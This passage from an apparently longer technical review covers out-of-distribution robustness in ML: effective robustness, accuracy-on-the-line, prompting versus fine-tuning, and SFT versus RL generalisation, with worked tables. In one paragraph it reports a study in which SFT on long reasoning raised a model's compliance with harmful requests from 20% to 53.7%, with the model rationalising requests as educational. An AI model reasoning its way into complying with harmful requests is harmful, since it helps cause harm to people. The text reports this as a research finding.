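With α/γ = 0.7, any linear classifier that scores 90% ID should score about 81.5% OOD. The derivation doesn't hold if someone chooses the shift after seeing the classifiers, as the makers of adversarial test sets do, or if pretraining has given some models information about the shift.

Real datasets provide exceptions too. Tumour-detection models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. For CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added to every pixel, ID accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Researchers therefore have to check that ID and OOD accuracy follow a line for their pair of test sets before they use it.

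### Effective robustness

If there is a line, the distance of a model above or below it measures what its ID score doesn't explain. Taori and colleagues introduced this measure for image classifiers in 2020 and called it effective robustness. To calculate it, researchers fit a line with intercept a and slope b to a group of baseline models, use the line to predict the OOD score of the model they are interested in, and subtract the prediction from its actual score:

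effective robustness = S_OOD − Φ(a + b × probit(S_ID))

Suppose the baseline models on a task with many labels follow the line probit(OOD) = −0.5 + 0.8 × probit(ID). Two further models have the same gap:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 90 | 70 |
| Probit of ID accuracy | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Predicted probit of OOD accuracy | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 46.8 |
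| Actual OOD accuracy (%) | 75 | 55 |
| ID–OOD gap (points) | 15 | 15 |
| Effective robustness (points) | 5.0 | 8.2 |

Y exceeds its predicted OOD accuracy by more than X does, although X scores higher on both test sets. A typical model has a gap of 23 points at Y's ID accuracy and 20 points at X's. The typical gap shrinks to 16 points at 95% ID accuracy and 8 points at 99%. A developer could therefore more than halve a model's gap by improving its ID accuracy, without any gain in effective robustness.

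This may explain part of the disagreement over model size. Some of the smaller drops that Calderon and colleagues found for larger models could simply reflect higher ID accuracy, with OOD accuracy rising along the same line. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, found that larger models lost less accuracy under gradual changes to the images, such as falling snow. But within one family of models, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 after removing the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy predicts, so the larger models did slightly worse than their ID accuracy predicted.

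Effective robustness depends on the fitted line, so a different line can reverse a ranking. If the baseline were probit(OOD) = −0.2 + 0.5 × probit(ID), X would be 8.0 points above its prediction and Y only 2.5. Each OOD score also has a standard error of about 2 points with 500 OOD items, so the 3.2-point difference between X and Y could easily be due to chance.

The measure also fails for models close to guessing. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that guessed would score 50% on both sets. The original line predicts an OOD score of 31% for this model, so its effective robustness would be 19 points, far more than X's or Y's.

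### Whether the line holds for language

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 language models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The ID set was SQuAD, and the 15 OOD sets included questions about news, film plots, school textbooks and medical articles. They transformed the scores with the logit function, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the ends of the scale much as the probit does.

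When scores were averaged over the OOD sets, all the fully fine-tuned models followed much the same trend, whatever their architecture. Larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 were not clearly further above this trend than smaller ones. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, made no noticeable difference either. A paper that reported only a higher OOD score for such a method could easily present an ordinary gain in accuracy as a gain in robustness.

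The trend differed between OOD sets. On new questions about Wikipedia, all the models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, improvements on SQuAD brought only small gains. On DROP, a reading test that requires steps such as counting and adding, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and then much faster. A straight line fitted to the weaker models would have underestimated the stronger models' DROP scores and made those models look unusually robust.

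Yuan and colleagues found even more variety in BOSS. They varied the size of the fine-tuned models, the number of training steps, the number of training examples and the share of parameters that training could change. Four patterns emerged:

| As the ID score rises, the OOD score ... | Where it occurred | Explanation that Yuan and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| rises in a straight line | Sentiment analysis, recognising names, most of toxicity detection | What the model learns about the task carries over |
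| rises slowly, then faster (bent line) | Question answering | The model learns shortcuts first and the task itself later |
| falls, then rises (V shape) | Mainly natural language inference | Middling models rely on word overlap, which better ones learn to ignore |
| falls | One toxicity set made by altering comments to fool a classifier | The alterations remove the shortcuts that raise the ID score |

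The V shape is the most awkward pattern for effective robustness, because on its falling side OOD scores drop as ID scores rise. Yuan and colleagues plot an example from MNLI to the adversarially collected set ANLI, but the differences in OOD score are small. All the ANLI scores lie between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three labels would give 33%, so most of the V reflects models scoring slightly below chance and then slightly above it.

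Some of the bend in the question-answering results may also come from the scale of the axes. Yuan and colleagues plotted ordinary scores, and a straight line in probits becomes a curve on ordinary axes. On the line from the worked example, raising ID accuracy from 60% to 80% adds 19 points of OOD accuracy, and raising it from 80% to 99% adds 34. This can't explain the bend on DROP, because Awadalla and colleagues had already transformed their scores.

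### What a straight line can conceal

Pooling different kinds of test examples can also produce a clean line. Suppose 800 of 1,000 film reviews are straightforward and 200 are ironic. A new version of a classifier rises from 80% to 88% accuracy on the straightforward reviews but falls from 50% to 40% on the ironic ones. Its overall accuracy rises from 74% to 78.4%, even though it relies more than before on a cue whose meaning irony reverses.

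Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups. They trained thousands of models and looked for OOD examples that the models with the highest ID accuracy tended to get wrong, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. They excluded examples that were simply hard to classify. In the remaining groups, higher ID accuracy no longer went with higher OOD accuracy. Selecting examples this way produces some of that result by itself, so the groups are convincing only if the pattern also appears in models that were not used to select them.

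*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line appears because popular OOD sets don't contain shifts that make shortcuts harmful. If so, the line is partly a property of the test sets researchers have chosen to build. The falling pattern in BOSS fits this argument, since that pattern came from a test set made to defeat a classifier. But noise in the training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), ID and OOD accuracy on coloured images of digits rose together when few labels were wrong, but when more were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

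### Models with different training data

A baseline also needs an ID set, and models with different training data don't share one. Suppose a classifier trained on appliance reviews scores 92% on appliances and 82% on books, while one trained on book reviews scores 82% on appliances and 92% on books. Both do equally well on films, at 81%. If the developers treat appliances as the ID set for both, the gap on films is 11 points for the appliance classifier and 1 point for the book classifier, so the book classifier seems far more robust. If they treat books as the ID set, the gaps are swapped and the appliance classifier seems far more robust.

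Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in real image classifiers. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from YFCC, and tested both on newer photographs. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line when ImageNet was the ID set, but the ImageNet models were mostly higher when the ID set came from YFCC. A model does relatively badly on an ID set that doesn't match its training data, so its predicted OOD score is low and its actual score can easily exceed it.

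Their remedy is to include an ID set for each training distribution. With two ID scores, x and y, the baseline becomes a plane instead of a line:

logit(predicted OOD score) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

One experiment combined models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on mixtures of the two. When CIFAR-10 was the only ID set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on a newer version of CIFAR-10. With both ID sets, the average fell to 0.6, so most of the ImageNet models' apparent robustness had come from the choice of ID set. Across all 148 models, the mean error of the predictions fell from 2.2 points to just under 1. Adding a second predictor always improves the fit somewhat, but with so many models it would be unlikely to halve the error unless it carried real information.

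The method assumes that the two ID sets resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD set. It also requires training many models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. Shi and colleagues compared only two datasets at a time because of the computation required. If a language model's pretraining corpus is unpublished, researchers can't tell which ID sets they would need.

Pretraining data do shift the trend for language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They compared a model's prediction error (loss) on general web text with its loss on the correct answers in benchmarks such as MMLU. If L_x and L_y are the two losses and E_x and E_y the lowest values each could reach, the relationship was approximately

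L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where K and κ are numbers fitted to the data. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve a great deal. Changing the model's size, the way it divides text into tokens or even its basic architecture moved it only slightly.

A single baseline is therefore reasonable for models pretrained on the same corpus, but it may not be for others. The curve is also for loss on the correct answer, which can follow it even when accuracy is no better than chance, as happened with one model that never did better than guessing on a set of science questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also had no matched pairs of ID and OOD sets, so their result supports a predictable relationship between scores on different texts more than it supports any particular measure of robustness.

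### Fine-tuned and prompted models

The missing ID set is the most serious problem when fine-tuned models are compared with prompted ones. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD has trained on tens of thousands of its questions, while a prompted model may see a few examples or none. Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models were well above the OOD trend for fine-tuned models. The model with the best SQuAD score did no better OOD than the best model prompted with examples, although it was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD. By Shi and colleagues' argument, we should expect prompted models to be somewhat above the trend, because SQuAD isn't their training distribution.

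Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned the same GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, the SQuAD score rose and effective robustness fell, which differences in size or pretraining can't explain. The prompted models' advantage depended on the test. On SearchQA, it disappeared for all but two of the largest models, GPT-J and OPT 175B.

In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, which they prompted with examples from the ID set. The table shows accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 scores for the others, with OOD scores averaged over three test sets:

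| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | Prompted, ID | Prompted, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Recognising names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher on every ID test set, but the prompted model had the higher OOD average on four of the five tasks. The exception was named entity recognition, where the prompted model had almost no gap between its ID and OOD scores but scored lower than the fine-tuned model on both. Comparing the gaps alone would therefore be misleading.

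The choice of OOD test sets also favoured the prompted model, text-davinci-003. Yuan and colleagues preferred sets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, but did not consider text-davinci-003's performance when choosing them. They acknowledge that its pretraining data may also have included some of the test sets. Calderon and colleagues, who didn't select their domains for difficulty, found a similar advantage for prompted models, but those models also differed in size from the fine-tuned ones.

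*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on models of the same size. It used seven of Meta's 2022 OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model received the same number of examples, usually 16, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and the experiment was repeated with ten different samples of examples. The tasks were natural language inference, with the word-overlap pairs of HANS as the OOD set, and paraphrase detection.

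The advantage of prompting disappeared when models of the same size were compared. With inference examples from MNLI, fine-tuning gave an average OOD score 9 points higher than prompting at 6.7 billion parameters and 8 points higher at 13 billion, while the two methods were equal at 30 billion. With examples from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, fine-tuning was 12 and 11 points ahead at the two smaller sizes and 2 points behind at the largest. Comparing the largest prompted model with the smallest fine-tuned ones would have led to the opposite conclusion, and earlier studies had often made roughly that comparison.

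The results behind these averages varied a lot. Even the largest prompted model did well on HANS in only 4 of 10 runs with MNLI examples. The fine-tuning results also depended on which checkpoint Mosbach and colleagues kept. The averages above use the checkpoint with the best ID score, and with that choice only the largest models did well OOD. Smaller models also did well when the checkpoint was chosen by OOD score, but that choice is less fair because it amounts to tuning on the test set.

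Newer comparisons still disagree, and the result seems to depend on what the models have to learn. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested how well large pretrained models drew conclusions from information in datasets built so that pretraining couldn't supply the answers. With the same data, models generalised more flexibly when the information was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it, though fine-tuned models sometimes handled reversed statements. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn in context.

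Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models invented languages. Each language consisted of strings of symbols that followed a grammar, so the experimenters could control exactly how far the test data was from the training data. The models saw up to 1,024 strings, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues then measured how reliably a model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a few symbols changed. They avoided comparing raw probabilities because these depend on the prompt as well as on what the model has learned.

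Fine-tuning was generally better than prompting on new strings from the training language. On other languages the two methods were equally good, and both worked only when the new language was close to the training language. Prompting results varied much more between models. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNLI and, like Mosbach and colleagues, found that fine-tuning did better OOD. They attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies partly to unequal model sizes, unequal numbers of examples and fine-tuning that stopped after as little as one pass through the data.

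These results are for particular models and can't show which method is more robust in general. Text-davinci-003 and the OPT models are several generations old, and the models in the 2026 study have at most 13 billion parameters. A developer choosing between the two methods would have to repeat the comparison on the model they plan to use, with the same examples for both methods.

### Whether one OOD set can stand in for another

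Effective robustness on one OOD set would be most useful if it predicted effective robustness on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether it does in natural language inference. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from MNLI or the older SNLI, and tracked each model's scores on seven OOD sets during training.

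Two OOD scores usually rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which takes four steps:

1. Save checkpoints during training, and measure the ID score and every OOD score at each one.
2. For each OOD set, fit a curve that predicts the OOD score from the ID score.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one at every checkpoint. The difference is called the residual.
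4. Calculate the correlation between the residuals of two OOD sets.

A residual is very similar to effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of from many models. Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and straight lines as the fitted curves:

| ID score | Set A: actual | Set A: predicted | Set A: residual | Set B: actual | Set B: predicted | Set B: residual |
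|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55 | 52 | +3 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 76 | 52 | 55 | −3 | 63 | 64 | −1 |
| 82 | 55 | 58 | −3 | 73 | 68 | +5 |
| 88 | 64 | 61 | +3 | 69 | 72 | −3 |

The actual scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.37, so progress on one seems to go with progress on the other. But the correlation between the residuals is −0.67, which means that, relative to its ID score, the model tends to do well on A at the checkpoints where it does badly on B.

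In the real experiments, the partial correlations followed no consistent pattern. Two OOD sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and switching between MNLI and SNLI as the training set made no systematic difference. A checkpoint that did well on HANS, for example, didn't reliably do well on ANLI.

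The final scores show how much the choice of test set can matter. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest models of the two families had similar ID scores (accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with guessing at 50):

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
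| PAWS (reordered sentences) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

On SciTail, the gap is 19 points for OPT and 37 for OLMo 2, so a researcher who tested only on that dataset would conclude that OPT is much more robust. On PAWS, the gap is 46 points for OPT and 28 for OLMo 2, which would lead to the opposite conclusion. Both differences are considerably larger than the variation between runs. No adjustment for ID scores could reconcile the two results, because the models' ID scores are less than 2 points apart.

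The lack of a pattern in the partial correlations is weaker evidence than these reversals. Several models scored close to 50% on some sets, so their residuals there were probably mostly noise, which tends to hide any real correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so three runs provide limited independent information even if they include many checkpoints. A partial correlation within a training run measures whether a model's fluctuations on two test sets coincide. Even if they don't, the two sets could still rank finished models in the same order of robustness.

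Boglioni and colleagues studied only inference, which has more OOD sets than most tasks, and only fine-tuning on small numbers of examples. They couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Results might be more consistent for sentiment analysis, given the straight lines in BOSS, or after fine-tuning on a full dataset.

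## A worked comparison: reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared two ways of training a model further, reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They concluded that models learn rules that carry over to new cases when trained with RL, but mostly memorise their training data when trained with SFT. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) still cites this result, along with other studies in which RL did better on OOD data, in document classification, medical questions and translation. Three later studies repeated the comparison with other training data, training lengths and test sets, and in each, SFT matched or beat RL under some conditions.

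### The two training methods

The main difference, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that SFT trains on experts' answers and RL trains on the model's own. SFT minimises the average of −log π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's answer y* after prompt x. RL maximises the average reward of the model's answers.

One common form of RL, called GRPO, draws several answers to each question and compares them with each other. An answer with reward r_i gets the weight

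A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would never have found.

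### A test with a changed rule

Chu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. They began with SFT, then continued from the same checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. They use "RL" to mean SFT followed by RL. Without the initial SFT, RL failed because the model's rambling answers couldn't be scored.

In their card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the OOD test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 is correct under the old rule and (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 under the new one. In the second task, the model followed directions through a city. It gave its turns as compass points in training and as "left" or "right" in the OOD test. Chu and colleagues also tried new images with the old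 rules. The table gives OOD scores in per cent:

| Task | What changed in the OOD test | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | Values of the face cards | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | Values of the face cards | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | Words for the turns | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with street photographs | Words for the turns | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
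| Cards, shown as images | Red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, with street photographs | Cities around the world instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score, but some of the differences mean less than they seem to. The scores for navigation with changed words count single steps rather than whole routes, and when the task used photographs, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The test in other cities had only 18 routes, so the drop from 16.7% to 11.1% after SFT is equivalent to completing two routes instead of three. The rise to 77.8% after RL, equivalent to 14 routes, is much too large to be chance.

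Every prompt stated the rule in force, so a model could in principle have adapted to a new one. But the rule never varied in training, so a model that had learned "a king is 10" would have scored the same on every training example as one that had learned "a king is worth whatever the prompt says". Neither method therefore trained the model to use the stated rule. At the start, the model could already often follow a new rule, as the 80.8% in navigation shows. The test therefore mostly measured whether further training preserved an ability that the training task didn't require, which RL did and SFT did not.

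The card test also changed more than the rule. Every OOD hand had to contain a face card, so the model had to calculate with numbers above 10 that it hadn't seen in training. About a third of random hands contain no face card, and the two rules agree on these. Even after RL, the model failed on 85% of the OOD hands.

The number of attempts mattered too. The model had up to five tries at each hand, with feedback after each, and it had practised this in RL but not in SFT. Chu and colleagues found that RL with ten tries raised the OOD score by 6.0 points, while RL with a single try raised it by only 0.5. They also ran SFT on examples that included failed attempts and feedback, and the OOD score still fell. They concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data, but adding failed attempts to the data does not vary the rule.

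### Varying the rule in training

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the fixed rule was the cause. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the commands to numbers or letters.

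They then built what they called fake environments, where the prompt gave new commands but the scoring program still accepted only the old ones. Qwen scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzle but was using the old commands despite the prompt. Llama showed the same pattern in both games. Qwen did not show it in the card game, where it scored 23% under a new rule and 1% in the fake environment.

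Lin and colleagues varied the rule across training examples so that reading it would help the model. Each Sokoban example used four random words as commands, and the card examples assigned various values to the face cards. After this training, Qwen solved between 84% and 92% of the puzzles with renamed commands. The training method was still ordinary SFT, so SFT itself can't have made the model ignore instructions.

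The card game is less clear. Lin and colleagues tested new values below 10 separately from the values that Chu and colleagues had used, and also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the results for Llama (success in per cent):

| Training | Face cards = 10 (ID) | Face cards = 5 | Face cards = 11, 12, 13 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one rule, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
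| SFT, varied rules, answers only | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, one rule, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 0 |
| SFT, varied rules, worked reasoning | 97 | 93 | 89 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 0 |

Training on varied rules raised the score from 0% to 64% when face cards counted as 5, but only to 6% under the original study's rule, where Qwen went from 6% to 7%. The model now interpreted the rule correctly but couldn't do the arithmetic with larger numbers, which it learned only when trained on worked reasoning. So varied prompts alone don't overturn Chu and colleagues' card-game result, although Lin and colleagues write that such prompts effectively resolve the earlier failures.

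In the card game, SFT on worked reasoning with a single rule beat RL, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The worked reasoning came from Qwen3 8B after RL on the same task, with incorrect answers removed, so SFT passed on what another model had learned through RL. Some of the RL runs were also weak baselines. In Sokoban, Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles after RL, compared with 92% after the simplest SFT. Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average over ID and OOD tests, which treats the methods alike but tunes all of them on the test sets.

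Varying the rules in training also changes what the test measures. For a model trained on many values for face cards, a value of 5 is a new rule of a familiar type. The same test set is further out of distribution for a model that has only seen face cards count as 10, because it has never seen the rule change.

### Early and late checkpoints

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether SFT on mathematics improves performance in other subjects. They trained Qwen3 14B, in the version without instruction tuning, on about 20,000 problems with long worked reasoning. A larger model had written the solutions, and they kept only those with correct answers. They measured performance throughout eight passes over the data, which took 640 steps. The scores are averages over three training runs, in per cent:

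| Test | Before training | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one pass, scores had risen slightly in programming and science but fallen by 6 points in following instructions. After eight passes, all three had improved, by 17, 22 and 4 points respectively. Subtracting the programming score from the mathematics score would not reveal this change, because the difference was 40.3 points before training and 40.8 at the end.

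The limit on answer length may have caused part of the dip. At step 20, answers to the science questions averaged about 23,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 before training and 9,000 at the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many answers were probably cut off before the model reached a conclusion.

Training for longer doesn't always help. With sixteen passes and a high, constant learning rate, scores fell again on most tests, including mathematics. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, success with renamed commands typically rose briefly and then collapsed towards zero. Stopping early would have made SFT look better in their test and worse in that of Ren and colleagues, so no single number of steps is fair in both. Researchers can choose the checkpoint by its score on ID validation data and publish the whole OOD curve, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

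Ren and colleagues also compared training schedules with the same number of steps. One pass over 20,000 examples gave 45.4% in programming and 46.8% in science. Eight passes over 2,500 examples, the same total, gave 51.7% and 59.9%, so repeating a small set worked better than training once on a large one. Eight passes over all 20,000 gave 55.1% and 63.3%, but that schedule used eight times as many examples per step and so needed more computation.

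### Better solutions and stronger models

The quality of the solutions made a large difference. Ren and colleagues kept the questions the same in three datasets and changed only the solutions. A fourth dataset replaced the questions with Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the card game above. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model after eight passes (scores in per cent):

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) |
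|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 |
| Short solutions by people, of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 59.0 |
| Short solutions by a larger model | 82.4 | 40.3 | 69.1 |
| The same solutions with the long reasoning before them | 95.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 91.5 | 43.8 | 65.4 |

The model lost 17 points in programming when fine-tuned on the solutions written by people. Researchers who used only this dataset would have concluded that SFT generalises badly. But the two sets of short solutions differ in authorship and style as well as quality, so quality may not explain the whole difference in results. The Countdown result is good evidence that a model can learn something more general than mathematical facts from worked reasoning, since the game requires little knowledge beyond arithmetic. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns procedures such as checking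 a result and going back after a mistake.

Weaker models gained much less from the same data. The programming score rose by 17.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, 1.9 for the 8-billion model and 3.8 for the 4-billion model, but fell by 2.1 for the 1.7-billion model. At the end of training, the smallest model still wrote about 29,000 tokens per programming problem, often repeating the same check, though its score on MMLU-Pro rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

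Some of the larger gains are harder to interpret. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 14.6% to 37.9% on GPQA-Diamond. These questions have four options, so the model started well below the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the improvement must come from giving a readable answer at all.

The training also made the model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge its responses. The model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training and 53.7% afterwards. When trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning, it fully complied with 23.3%, so the reasoning seems to be responsible for most of the increase. The model often reasoned its way to answering, for instance by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. Someone who tested only programming and science would have missed this and concluded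 that the training generalised well.

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same questions for the same number of steps. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 55.1% against 44.0% in programming and 63.3% against 51.2% in science. The RL scores are from the better of two runs. However, SFT trained on a larger model's solutions, while RL had only the model's own attempts. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general.

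### Eight answers per question against one

Even when both methods use the same questions, they may not use the same amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 17,391 mathematics problems. In RL, the model wrote eight answers to each problem, but a typical SFT dataset contains one per problem. They therefore tried SFT with larger datasets, using answers written by the model they had trained with RL. Their OOD score is an average over twelve benchmarks, which include science, planning, common sense and exam questions in Chinese. It rose from 33.8 before training to 43.8 after RL.

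| What the SFT data matched | Question–answer pairs | Average OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| The questions, with one correct answer each where available | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| Only the questions solved at least once during RL | about 10,000 | Higher than with 14,512 pairs |
| The number of correct answers during RL | about 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| The number of all answers during RL, right or wrong | about 138,000 | 43.7 |

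The improvement with 10,000 pairs shows that a larger dataset isn't always better. Using these pairs also makes the comparison fairer, because in GRPO a question has no effect on the model if all eight answers are wrong. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers in the last dataset improved the score further. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions another study in which training on incorrect reasoning improved OOD performance.

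Larger datasets also take longer to train on, so Hou and colleagues ran a control with fewer answers and more passes over the data. With roughly equal computation, its OOD scores were lower than those from training on the full 138,000 pairs. They attribute the benefit of more answers to the variety of solution methods. Another model labelled the methods in each answer, and rare methods appeared more often in the larger datasets. When they removed answers with rare methods from the training data, the model used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, and the number of correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40.

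The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. Fine-tuning on 138,000 answers from Qwen3 14B, a stronger model, gave an OOD score of only 36.7. A mixture of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B reached 44.4, against 43.8 for RL, and Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. But each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test items, and they trained each model only once and picked the best of several mixtures by its OOD score, so the evidence supports a tie. It also doesn't show that developers could skip RL, since most of the answers in the best mixture came from a model already trained with it.

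Roughly two-thirds of RL's apparent advantage over SFT in generalisation came from two of the twelve benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. Without them, the advantage shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0 over the model fine-tuned on one answer per question from Qwen3 14B, and from 5.1 points to 1.6 over the model fine-tuned on the 14,512 answers in the table's first row. At least some of the difference was probably due to answer format. The first of these SFT models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, while the RL model scored 45.7%. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would give about 10%, and most of the SFT model's answers must have been missing or unreadable to the scoring program.

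### Which findings conflict

The four studies use "OOD" for quite different things:

| Study | ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Card game and navigation under the training rule | The same tasks with another stated rule, or with new images |
| Lin and colleagues | Card game and Sokoban under the training rule | The same games with new rules, larger numbers or larger boards |
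| Ren and colleagues | Mathematics problems | Programming, science and other subjects |
| Hou and colleagues | Mathematics problems | Twelve benchmarks, mostly outside mathematics |

The first two studies keep the same task but change something about it, while the last two test whether training on one task helps with others. Programming and science are OOD relative to the mathematics training, but hardly relative to pretraining. A model could easily pass one kind of test and fail the other, so the improvement in programming that Ren and colleagues found is compatible with the collapse in navigation that Chu and colleagues found.

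Chu et al. and Lin et al. disagree about the cause of the collapse. Lin et al. reproduced the failure, then removed much of it by changing only the training data. This is strong evidence that SFT does not inevitably produce memorisation. The original measurements still accurately describe what can happen when developers run SFT on bare answers with a single fixed prompt.

Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over a small dataset beat one pass over a large one, whereas Hou and colleagues found that more distinct answers beat more passes. One possible reason for the difference is that Hou and colleagues had several answers to many of the same questions, so their model saw those questions repeatedly even in a single pass. Their runs also processed about six times as many examples as the two schedules that Ren and colleagues compared. Repetition may help most early in training, when a model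 is still learning to produce long reasoning, but neither study tested this.

The studies also disagree about which method wins when SFT has one answer per question. Hou and colleagues found that RL did better, and Ren and colleagues found that SFT did. Hou and colleagues trained for one pass and Ren and colleagues for eight, so the losing SFT models may have stopped too early. The base models and the sources of the solutions differed too, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Bugs in the training software can also change the results of such comparisons. According to the survey, they made some methods seem to beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL, which came out ahead once the bugs were fixed.
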